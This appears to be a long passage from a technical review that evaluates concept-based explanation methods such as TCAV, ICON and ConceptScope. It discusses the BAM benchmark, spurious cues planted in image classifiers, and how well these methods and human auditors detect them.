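Goyal and colleagues conclude that both the conditional difference and TCAV overstate the object's importance. This is fair for the conditional difference, which is on the same scale as CaCE. But TCAV is on a different scale, where an unused concept should score 0.5 instead of 0. It counts the pictures in which the object raises the bathroom score, regardless of how much. An object that raised the score by 0.13 in every picture should therefore have a TCAV score of 1, so 0.723 is not obviously too high. TCAV also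 puts the four mixtures in the right order.

TCAV hardly separates a moderate effect from a large one. Between the 99/50 and 99/1 mixtures, the true effect more than doubles, from 0.328 to 0.694, but the TCAV score rises only from 0.944 to 1.000. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) converts TCAV scores so that 0.5 becomes 0 and both extremes become 1, but the two mixtures are still close together on that scale, at 0.888 and 1.000.

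Comparing BAM with two of the paper's other datasets gives the criticism better support. In BARS, which contains images of red and green bars, the network identifies the bars' orientation and the concept is colour. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the network tells women from men and the concept is blonde hair. Nobody can know the concept's true effect for real portraits, so Goyal and colleagues approximated it with StarGAN, a program that recolours hair.

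| Mixture | BARS: effect, TCAV | BAM: effect, TCAV | CelebA: effect, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00, 0.76 | 0.13, 0.723 | 0.049, 0.755 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.694, 1.000 | 0.523, 1 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39, 0.96 | 0.328, 0.944 | 0.176, 0.953 |

For each mixture, the three TCAV scores are within 0.04 of each other, although the networks, the concepts and the sizes of the effects all differ. Three rows are not much evidence, but this is what we would expect if TCAV scores tracked the correlation in the pictures more closely than the network's use of the concept.

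The clearest error is in another version of BARS, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars are red. The trained network made the same predictions when Goyal and colleagues swapped the colours, so colour had no effect, but the TCAV score was 1.0. They suggest that the correlation caused TCAV's error. This needs further explanation, because TCAV's derivatives come from the network, not the labels.

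The correlation can affect the TCAV score through the CAV. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, and the second is +1 for green and −1 for red. If the concept pictures come from the biased set, 90% of the green bars are vertical and 90% of the red bars are horizontal, so the average activation is (0.8, 1) for green bars and (−0.8, −1) for red ones. The pattern-CAV for "green" is the difference between these averages, (1.6, 2), which points partly towards "vertical". If the network's output increases with the first unit and doesn't depend on the second, every derivative along this CAV is positive and the TCAV score is 1. With a balanced set of concept pictures, the CAV would be (0, 2) and the derivatives would be exactly 0.

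A CAV from a linear classifier would tilt less, because colour alone separates the two sets of pictures. But even a slight tilt or a very small real response to colour is enough for a score of 1. Repeating the BARS test with balanced concept pictures would help show which of these caused the error.

Rane and colleagues showed that correlation in the pictures used for the explanation can distort a method's results even when the network stays the same. They trained a network to diagnose skin conditions on photographs that did not show a microscope lens. Then they inserted a lens into a growing share of the melanoma pictures used for the explanations, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, linear probes gave the lens more importance, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts and classes. The lens's share stayed high under TCAV, both with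 classifier-based CAVs and with pattern-CAVs.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. Rane and colleagues reason that the network cannot have learned to rely on something it never saw. That is true, but an unfamiliar lens could still change the output by covering part of the skin. Inserting the lens into pictures one at a time would measure this effect.

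### Estimating the effect without the cut-out

Most photographs have no matching version without the concept, so Goyal and colleagues tried to generate one with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder draws a picture from a code, a class label and a concept label.

The decoder estimate starts from random codes. The decoder generates two pictures from each code, one with the concept label on and one with it off, and the estimate is the average difference between the classifier's scores for the two. The encoder–decoder estimate instead encodes a real picture, generates a new version with the concept label reversed, and compares the classifier's scores for the real and generated pictures. This second method can also be applied to a single picture. For example, one classifier was trained on portraits in which 95% of the women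 and 5% of the men wore glasses. When the model regenerated a picture of one woman without her glasses, the classifier's score for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40.

On the BAM pictures, the decoder estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect. The encoder–decoder estimate was at most half the true effect in the two mixtures with the strongest correlation. It did even worse on BARS with the 99/50 mixture, where it gave 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. If nearly every bathroom in the training data has the object, the code for a bathroom may include the object too, and reversing the label may then fail to remove it. The method also compares a real picture with a drawing, so general flaws in the drawing can affect the score. Comparing two drawings of the same picture, one for each concept label, would avoid this problem.

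The generative model learns from the same correlated pictures as the classifier, so it may draw a car when the user asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The user can treat the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and can add a random label, which should have none. For a set of coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests the estimate is badly wrong, though an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

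Newer generators produce better images but aren't necessarily better for measuring CaCE. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a model that lets users switch concepts on and off during generation. The model preserves correlations between features, which helps the images look natural. But if switching on "car" also adds a bicycle, the change in the classifier's score isn't the effect of the car alone.

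*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) edits real photographs instead. A language model that accepts images names the things in a photograph, a second program outlines each of them, and a third erases them one at a time and fills the gap. The estimated effect of each thing is the fall in the classifier's score when it is erased. On 15,380 photographs, erasing the most influential thing lowered a ResNet50's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for regions chosen by a rival method. A larger fall is not necessarily a more accurate estimate, because erasing a larger area usually destroys more evidence.

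Russo and colleagues argue that the filling does no harm, because the original and edited pictures differed little on a standard measure for comparing two collections of pictures. But two collections can be similar overall even if many individual pictures show visible traces of editing. BAM would allow a more direct check, in which someone erases a pasted dog with the same program and compares the classifier's score for the result with its score for the original scene.

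Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, measure how often a concept would be enough to change the network's answer. For the bathroom network, this would mean taking pictures that lack the object and are labelled "shower" by the network, adding the object, and counting how many become "bathroom". If 30 out of 100 change, the probability of sufficiency is 0.3. Their method also uses a causal model of how concepts affect one another, so changing one concept can change others. CaCE keeps the others fixed. The explanation depends partly on whether the causal model is right.

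Another approach is to build the causal link into the network. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) add a new output stage to a trained network that passes all information through vectors for named concepts. During training, they penalise the new stage if concepts absent from a picture affect its output. They note that they measure the effect of the concept vectors on the output, not the effect of changes to the picture. If the vector for "red plumage" responds to a bird's crest instead, changing the vector would not reveal the mistake, but changing the bird's colour in the picture would.

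### Planting a correlation does not guarantee reliance

Goyal and colleagues mention that when two scenes were easy to tell apart, the networks learned not to use the object, and its effect was zero. Pasting an object into most pictures of one class creates a correlation in the data, but the experimenter still has to measure whether the network relies on it. Otherwise, a method that correctly gives the object no importance could seem to have missed a shortcut. Yang and Kim's variants with dogs needed the same check.

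The BARS results show that a network's reliance on colour can change sharply with the training mixture. Colour had no effect on the network trained with 90% red horizontal bars and 10% red vertical bars, but an effect of 0.47 on one trained with a 98/2 mixture. A network that used only colour would misclassify one bar in ten in the first set, but only one in fifty in the second.

How easily a network can pick up a feature also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this the feature's availability, as distinct from how well it predicts the label, and found that deeper networks were more biased towards easily learned shortcuts. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that a very deep network trained on coloured digits relied on colour more than a small one did. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was also easier to learn when it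 correlated more strongly with the true label. These findings suggest that the network in the bathroom experiment was likely to rely on the object, because the rooms were hard to tell apart and the object was always in the same place.

A network can also depend on the object in hard pictures even if the measured effect in easy ones is zero. Suppose a network adds up its evidence for "bathroom" and converts the total to a probability with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the object adds 2 to the total. If the rest of an easy picture contributes 8, the object raises the probability from 0.9997 to 0.99995, which would round to no effect. If the rest of a dark or blurred picture contributes 0, the same object raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. Measuring the change in the total as well as in the probability would reveal this dependence.

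### Training a network to separate the concepts

David, Liu and Fong (2020), in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, used BAM to test a way of removing a network's dependence on a correlated object. They pasted either a truck or a zebra into every picture of ten scenes, so a network could not succeed just by noticing that something had been pasted in. In unbiased scenes, half the pictures had trucks. In biased scenes, the share of trucks, $\rho$, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. They varied the number of biased scenes from one to ten.

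Their method makes each scene's concept vector perpendicular to the direction that separates trucks from zebras. Let $\beta_c$ be the vector for scene $c$, and let $\nu$ be the truck vector minus the zebra vector. The training penalty is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}=\sum_c\left(\frac{\beta_c'\cdot\nu}{\lVert\beta_c'\rVert\,\lVert\nu\rVert}\right)^2.$$

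The concept vectors belong to small classifiers outside the network, so a penalty on $\beta_c$ would turn the vectors without changing the network. David and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to $\beta_c'$, which is $\beta_c$ after one more step of training on the network's activations. That step depends on the network's weights, so the penalty can change the weights too.

They used four measures of bias. The most relevant is the difference in accuracy between pictures of a scene with trucks and pictures of the same scene with zebras. Because they assigned the objects at random within each scene, this difference is good evidence that the network relies on the object. The other three are how well a second classifier can predict the object from the network's final scores, the cosine between $\beta_c$ and $\nu$, and the cosine between $\nu$ and the gradient of the scene's score.

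With one biased scene, the bowling alley, an ordinary ResNet-50 had the smallest accuracy gap when $\rho$ was 0.5, and the gap grew as $\rho$ moved towards 0 or 1. The new method and adversarial debiasing, an older method that trains the network to prevent a second classifier from guessing the object, both kept the gap small for most values of $\rho$. With seven biased scenes that always had trucks, the adversarial method still worked, but the new one barely reduced the gap.

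How much information the object gives about the scene helps to explain why some cases were harder. When the biased scenes always have trucks, knowing the object gives 0.09 bits of information about the scene with one biased scene, 0.23 bits with three, and 0.31 bits with five or seven. It gives none with ten, because every picture has a truck. David and colleagues found almost no bias in that case.

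They also found that bias increased in the scenes they had left balanced. The same arithmetic explains this. Seven scenes always have trucks, so a zebra can appear only in the other three, and a picture with a zebra has a one-in-three chance of showing each of them. A picture with a truck has only about a one-in-seventeen chance of showing each of them. The object therefore helps to identify a scene even when trucks and zebras are equally common in it.

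The results give little reason to treat perpendicular vectors as proof that a network has stopped relying on a concept. Adversarial debiasing reduced the accuracy gap but hardly changed the angles between the vectors. With seven biased scenes, the new method brought the vectors closer to perpendicular but did not reduce the accuracy gap. In a test on MSCOCO photographs of people, with gender as the concept, the average cosine went from −0.41 to almost 0, but the average accuracy gap fell only from 0.131 to 0.125, well within the margin of error.

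Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network unchanged and make the CAVs perpendicular to one another after training. In one test, they added a timestamp to 40% of CelebA's blonde portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the portraits with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp, and its accuracy fell when they added one to every test picture.

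They then tried to remove the dependence by subtracting the timestamp's CAV from the activations. With an ordinary pattern-CAV, accuracy on the stamped pictures improved slightly, but accuracy on clean pictures dropped sharply because the subtraction also removed useful features. With the perpendicular CAV, the network did well on both. This is stronger evidence than an angle, since they tested the network by changing the pictures. However, the separation made some CAVs less accurate, including the one for telling which faces were young.

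## Spurious cues that nobody has named in advance

Anyone who tests an explanation method on BAM knows to check for the dog, but someone who audits a real classifier may not know which concept to check. TCAV gives scores only for concepts that the user supplies. If a network diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, TCAV will not reveal this unless someone thinks to test for the tag.

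The main test of this problem is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which Been Kim also co-authored. The researchers planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs instead of using BAM, trained networks to rely on the cues, and checked whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know about them.

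### Planting a cue and checking that the network uses it

The networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, and told ten breeds of dog apart. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the pre-puberty group.

To check that the networks relied on the cues, Adebayo and colleagues calculated a spurious score. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class. If $f(x)$ is the predicted label for picture $x$, $j$ is the marked class and $x+c$ is the picture with cue $c$ added, the score is

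$$P\big[f(x+c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big].$$

If a network assigns 400 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 360 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Networks between the two thresholds belong to neither group, so the test covers only very strong reliance, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

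### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

They then made three comparisons:

| Measure | Pictures | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | With the cue | The spurious network's explanation and an ideal one that credits only the cue | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | Without the cue | The spurious network's explanation and a normal network's | Low similarity |
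| False alarm | With the cue | A normal network's explanation and the spurious network's | Low similarity |

The second measure represents the situation of an auditor who does not know the cue and has only ordinary pictures. If both networks produce the same explanations for those pictures, the auditor has no warning of the cue.

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions radiologists examine to judge a child's age, such as the wrist. For the dogs, they were features such as floppy ears and colour. Adebayo and colleagues compared the networks' concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

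TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they supplied that as a concept too. When they used only the ordinary concepts, the test found no difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three cues.

This last result is unsurprising given TCAV's formula. Suppose a normal network computes the probability of "pre-puberty" as $\sigma(4w)$, where $w$ is the evidence from the wrist, and a spurious one computes $\sigma(4t+0.1w)$, where $t$ is the evidence from the tag. The second network barely uses the wrist, but more wrist evidence still raises its output slightly in every picture, so "wrist" has a TCAV score of 1 in both networks. A score that accounts for the size of the effect, such as ICS, might have shown the drop, but Adebayo and colleagues tested only TCAV.

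Finding no difference is also weak evidence that none exists, especially with few concepts. If the test compared six scores with six others, the two sets would have to barely overlap to count as different. The false alarm result is harder to interpret because Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than pixel methods, but their table shows no significant difference on this measure. By their own definition, that would mean the normal and spurious networks looked alike.

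The pixel methods also found the tag when the pictures contained it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between their maps and the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blur, it was only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, which did not rely on it.

For X-rays without the tag, three of the four pixel methods produced maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between spurious and normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an auditor, although they class values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points would also produce different maps. The measure has no baseline for that variation, so it can't show how much of the difference between spurious and normal networks comes from the tag.

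### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues and the others were not. They saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, or, in the control group, only the predictions. These are the median answers:

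| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among the people who received the warning, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2 compared with 4 in the control group. Without the warning, no group conclusively rejected it. The three groups with explanations gave it a neutral 3, one point below the control group.

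The medians suggest that the warning made TCAV's users stricter in general, since they gave both models a lower rating with it. They rated the spurious model one point below the normal one with or without the warning, as did SmoothGrad's users. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but they are a reason not to read the 2 as proof that TCAV helped people tell the models apart much better than SmoothGrad did.

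### Differences that people cannot see

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) supplied the missing baseline for pixel methods by training 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starting points and measuring how much their explanations differed. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's explanations were further from the normal ones, on average, than those of any of the 12. An ordinary thirteenth network would be flagged as abnormal by chance roughly one time in 13.

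Four of Denain and Steinhardt's abnormal networks were trained on images, 10% to 100% of which had the class number printed in a corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks from 50 ordinary test images, Guided Backpropagation detected two, and GradCAM detected one. Denain and Steinhardt did not test TCAV. Their results show that a cue can affect explanations of images that do not contain it, though an auditor would need a dozen normal networks for comparison to notice the effect.

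Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues. They asked whether explanations contain enough information to identify a network that relies on a spurious cue, even if people miss it. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing, whatever form the explanations take, so the score can compare heat maps with concepts.

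The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. Cardozo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients for the heat maps and Concept Model Extraction for the concepts. Concept Model Extraction predicts from a network's activations which concepts a picture contains. It therefore measures what a network encodes, whereas TCAV is meant to measure what the network uses. The last column covers only pictures without the cue, from classes the cue did not mark.

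| Dataset and cue | Heat maps | Influential pictures | Concepts | Concepts, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

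Concepts were the weakest explanation in five of the six cases. They always did better than guessing, but the lowest scores were only just above chance, given a margin of error of about 0.04. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified spurious networks almost perfectly from heat maps, even for unrelated pictures. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would help a person identify the spurious networks.

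Each score is for a single explanation, and an auditor can look at many. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 pictures would raise a classifier's accuracy from 58% to about 95%. Errors for the same network are surely correlated, so the real gain would be smaller, but a score of 0.58 may still be useful.

These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had a great advantage over the human participants. It learned from 140 networks whose makers had labelled them by whether they relied on the cue. Anyone who can assemble such a collection already knows the cue. An auditor usually has one network and no labels, like the participants who received no warning. Training the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then testing it on networks that rely on noise, would match the auditor's problem more closely.

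### Concepts that the user does not supply

A program can also propose the concepts. ACE, an early method for this, cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments together and gives each group to TCAV as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and that it did not work for the stripes or the blur. That rate might be enough for the tag, because 50 tags from 200 X-rays would still form a noticeable group. A blurred background is much harder to cut out as a separate segment.

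Users also have to understand the concepts that a program finds. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked 240 people to work out which features a network used to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal. The two kinds differed in the position of their legs, and colour also gave some information about the class. People who saw automatically discovered concepts judged about 32% of the features correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, while people who saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's output judged 81% correctly.

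The concepts misled people, and fewer than one in five recognised that the background was irrelevant. Each concept was shown as a set of highlighted regions, which often covered the whole animal and so could not separate its colour from its shape. The concepts were also weakly correlated with the network's output, so better ones might have helped. Sixt and colleagues considered BAM unsuitable for such a study because its pictures look artificial and lead people to suspect the background.

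Of three newer methods, one finds concepts in the dataset, one in the network's mistakes and one in its weights. The published tests of all three included Waterbirds but not BAM. Like BAM, Waterbirds is made by pasting objects into scenes, in this case birds from one collection onto backgrounds from Places. The type of bird matches the background in 95% of the training pictures, whereas BAM's standard set is balanced.

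### Searching the dataset

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for concepts that are unusually common in a class. It trains a sparse autoencoder on picture representations from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space. The autoencoder rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and each feature serves as a concept.

For each class, they separate the concepts that define it from those that merely accompany it. Let $P$ be CLIP's similarity between a picture and the name of the class. They calculate $P$ for the whole picture, for the picture with the concept's region hidden, and for that region alone. The alignment score is the average over the class's pictures of

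$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{whole}}}{P_{\text{hidden}}}+\frac{P_{\text{alone}}}{P_{\text{whole}}}\right).$$

Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30. If the similarity is 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 for the shell alone, the shell scores 1.2. If it is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 for the beach alone, the beach scores about 0.82. High-scoring concepts count as part of the class. Choi and Lim label any other concept as a bias if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

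To validate ConceptScope, Choi and Lim retrieved ten test pictures for each bias they had found in the training data and counted how many contained the known cue. On Waterbirds and CelebA all of them did, but two older methods also scored 100% there. On NICO++, a harder test in which each class has its own typical context, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. Choi and Lim also found biases in ImageNet that nobody had annotated, such as necklaces on mannequins.

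ConceptScope describes the dataset, not the classifier trained on it, and that classifier may ignore the necklaces. By the published formula, the method can also flag a concept that carries no information about the label, because it compares the concept with others in the same class rather than with its frequency in other classes. In BAM's $k=1.0$ variant, every scene has a dog, so "dog" would probably count as a bias for all ten. Running ConceptScope on that variant and on the standard set would be a simple test for false alarms.

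### Searching the network's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) examine a trained classifier. They need pictures with class labels, but no labels for possible cues. They cut the pictures that the network assigns to a class into patches, then factorise the patches' activations into about ten concept vectors with no negative entries.

Next they look at the network's mistakes. A waterbird that the network calls a landbird presumably has a waterbird's body, so the missing evidence may be the water. For each mistake, they change the activations by one step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely and record which concepts switch on or off. A concept's bias score is

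$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}}),$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the increase in the share of missed waterbirds with the concept active, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the decrease in that share among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. If the step raises the share with "water" active from 25% to 90% in the first group and lowers it from 90% to 30% in the second, the score is $(0.65+0.60)/2$, or 0.625. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a bias. Neither term can exceed 1, so a concept needs support from both kinds of mistake to pass.

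On Waterbirds, the patches that most strongly activated the flagged concepts mostly showed background. Vitry and colleagues then removed those concepts from the activations without retraining the network. Accuracy in the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the highest error rate, rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the network relied on the flagged concepts, although the direction representing a concept can combine background with useful features.

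The results for CelebA were less clear. The known cue for blond hair was gender, but the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with it, and some seemed to represent the length or shape of the hair. Removing the flagged concepts still raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network used many small signs of gender that no single patch contains. The flagged concepts may have captured part of the cue without including anything a user would call "gender".

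A third test, on coloured digits, shows the risk of false alarms. In networks trained on balanced colours, the method flagged between one and two concepts per network on average with the threshold of 0.55. Removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the pictures used for the audit. Vitry and colleagues nevertheless write that their method does not invent biases in these networks, where no concept scored above 0.7. A higher threshold would avoid these false alarms but might miss real cues. The method also relies on the network's mistakes, and pictures with the same bias as the training data may produce few useful mistakes.

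### Searching the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, a method that can look for a cue even when the cue and the class always appear together in the available pictures. It trains a single linear layer on CLIP's representations. The weights for each class begin as CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "fire truck", and training moves them towards whatever else helps to predict the class.

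A captioning program describes the training pictures, and another program extracts keywords from the captions. After a language model and a dictionary remove words related to the classes, BEE compares the remaining words with the trained weights. If $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ and $e_i$ is CLIP's representation of word $i$, the score is

$$s_{k,i}=w_k\cdot e_i-\min_{k'}\,(w_{k'}\cdot e_i).$$

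A word scores highly if it fits one class much better than the class it fits worst. On Waterbirds, BEE found "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds.

Păduraru and colleagues then removed every bird on the wrong background from the training data, so bird type and background were perfectly correlated. They retrained the layer with a penalty for favouring any class on BEE's words. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random words unrelated to the classes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

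Their most striking result is from ImageNet, where BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. A separately trained ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl in the second set. The frequent answer "fire truck" is strong evidence that the firemen mattered, whereas the fall in accuracy alone could mean that the birds were smaller or partly hidden. Pasting firemen into the original peafowl pictures, as BAM does with dogs, would measure their effect more exactly.

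BEE can only find cues that the captions mention. A caption is likely to mention a fireman but not a slight blur in the background, which is the cue that TCAV missed even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it. BEE also examines a linear layer on top of CLIP, so a finding about another network needs a separate test, like the one with the ResNet-50.

### Recognising a cue and finding one blind

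A method for discovering concepts also needs a way to identify which ones are spurious. *S²COPE* (2026) tested concept discovery on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. Its generator produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without being given the names of any artifacts, but the researchers used labels for the patches to choose which concepts to filter out of the training data. Retraining on the filtered data reduced the errors caused by adding a patch to malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates this choice by looking for concepts that influence a class in the network but rarely appear with it in pictures, and illustrates the results with freight cars and hummingbirds.

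In most of these tests, the researchers already knew the cue, which makes it easy to choose settings that find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, observe that interpretability tools have found previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases. They attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on a particular dataset. If none of the pictures in the dataset contains the cue, explaining those pictures is unlikely to reveal it.

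*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) set a stricter test. The organisers planted four secret cues in an image classifier, and competitors could use any method to find them. Each cue was an everyday object that could trigger a wrong answer.

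## What a test on pasted objects shows about other images and models

BAM's results concern networks trained on pictures with pasted objects, but most people who want explanations work with ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim concede that a method can do well on BAM and still explain real images wrongly. They argue that the test is still useful because BAM is simpler than most real applications, so a method that fails on BAM will probably fail on harder tasks too.

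They add that giving less importance to less important features is a good property on any dataset. That is true, but a method that has this property on BAM may not have it on other datasets.

### When failing an easy test counts

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all explanation methods are reliable on photographs, and that reliable methods pass BAM 95% of the time while unreliable ones pass it 60% of the time. A method that fails then has only an 11% chance of being reliable, while a method that passes has a 61% chance. With these numbers, failing BAM is strong evidence that a method is unreliable, but passing is only weak evidence that it is reliable, as Yang and Kim say.

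Suppose that pasting creates a difficulty that photographs don't have, so that reliable methods pass only 70% of the time. A method that fails the test would then have a 43% chance of being reliable, not much lower than the 50% it started with. The argument therefore works only if nearly every method that succeeds on photographs also succeeds on pasted objects.

BAM is clearly easier in some respects. Each picture has one pasted object, the dataset records exactly which pixels belong to it, and in the standard set each object is equally common in every scene. But pasting also changes the pictures in ways that could make the task different rather than easier.

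### Edges, size and position

A dog pasted into a scene has a sharp outline, which a dog photographed on a brown rug may lack. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges, so it may do worse on BAM than on softer pictures. BAM would then exaggerate a real fault, since the method also traced edges in other tests. The outline may help TCAV, however, by making the examples of "dog" easy to separate from the empty scenes. Pasting can therefore distort any ranking that includes both methods.

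The size of the object matters too. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured its effect on classifiers, but not on explanation methods. They cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with a program, and pasted the object back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classifies 80.2% of the original photographs correctly.

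| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background | Centre, random background, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 54.6% |
| 14% | 62.2% | 23.4% | 24.2% | 69.8% |
| 25% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 75.3% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 17 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture, and by 39 points when it filled a seventh. Position made little difference except for the smallest objects. In a harder version of the test, Fatima and colleagues used backgrounds that are easy to identify without their usual object, such as bobsled runs and volleyball courts. Nine of the ten pasted classes were dog breeds, and the network recognised none of the smallest objects when they were placed in the corner.

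In ImageNet, the main object fills about half the picture on average. BAM's objects probably cover 11% to 25%. Over that range, this network went from usually missing the object to usually recognising it. BAM's own networks do not have this trouble because they trained on pasted pictures. In the last column, fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures of every kind tripled the accuracy for medium-sized objects on random backgrounds, which shows how much such training can change a network.

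A network trained on composites therefore treats objects and backgrounds differently from one trained on photographs. A good explanation method should work on both, since it is supposed to describe whatever the network does. BAM cannot show that a method does so, because it only tests explanations of networks trained on composites.

The cut-outs can also be poor. Fatima and colleagues mostly pasted rectangles, which include some of the original background. When they instead used a segmentation program to cut along the object's outline, accuracy for the largest objects in the centre of random backgrounds fell from 55.9% to 31.3%. They blame inaccurate outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects, but losing the original background may also have lowered accuracy.

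### Hidden scenes and cues without a place

A pasted dog hides a random part of the scene, so training on such pictures encourages a network to use many parts of a room. A network trained on bedroom photographs with nothing pasted over them might rely almost entirely on the bed. An explanation method that works well on the first network could still fail on the second, for instance by spreading importance over the whole room.

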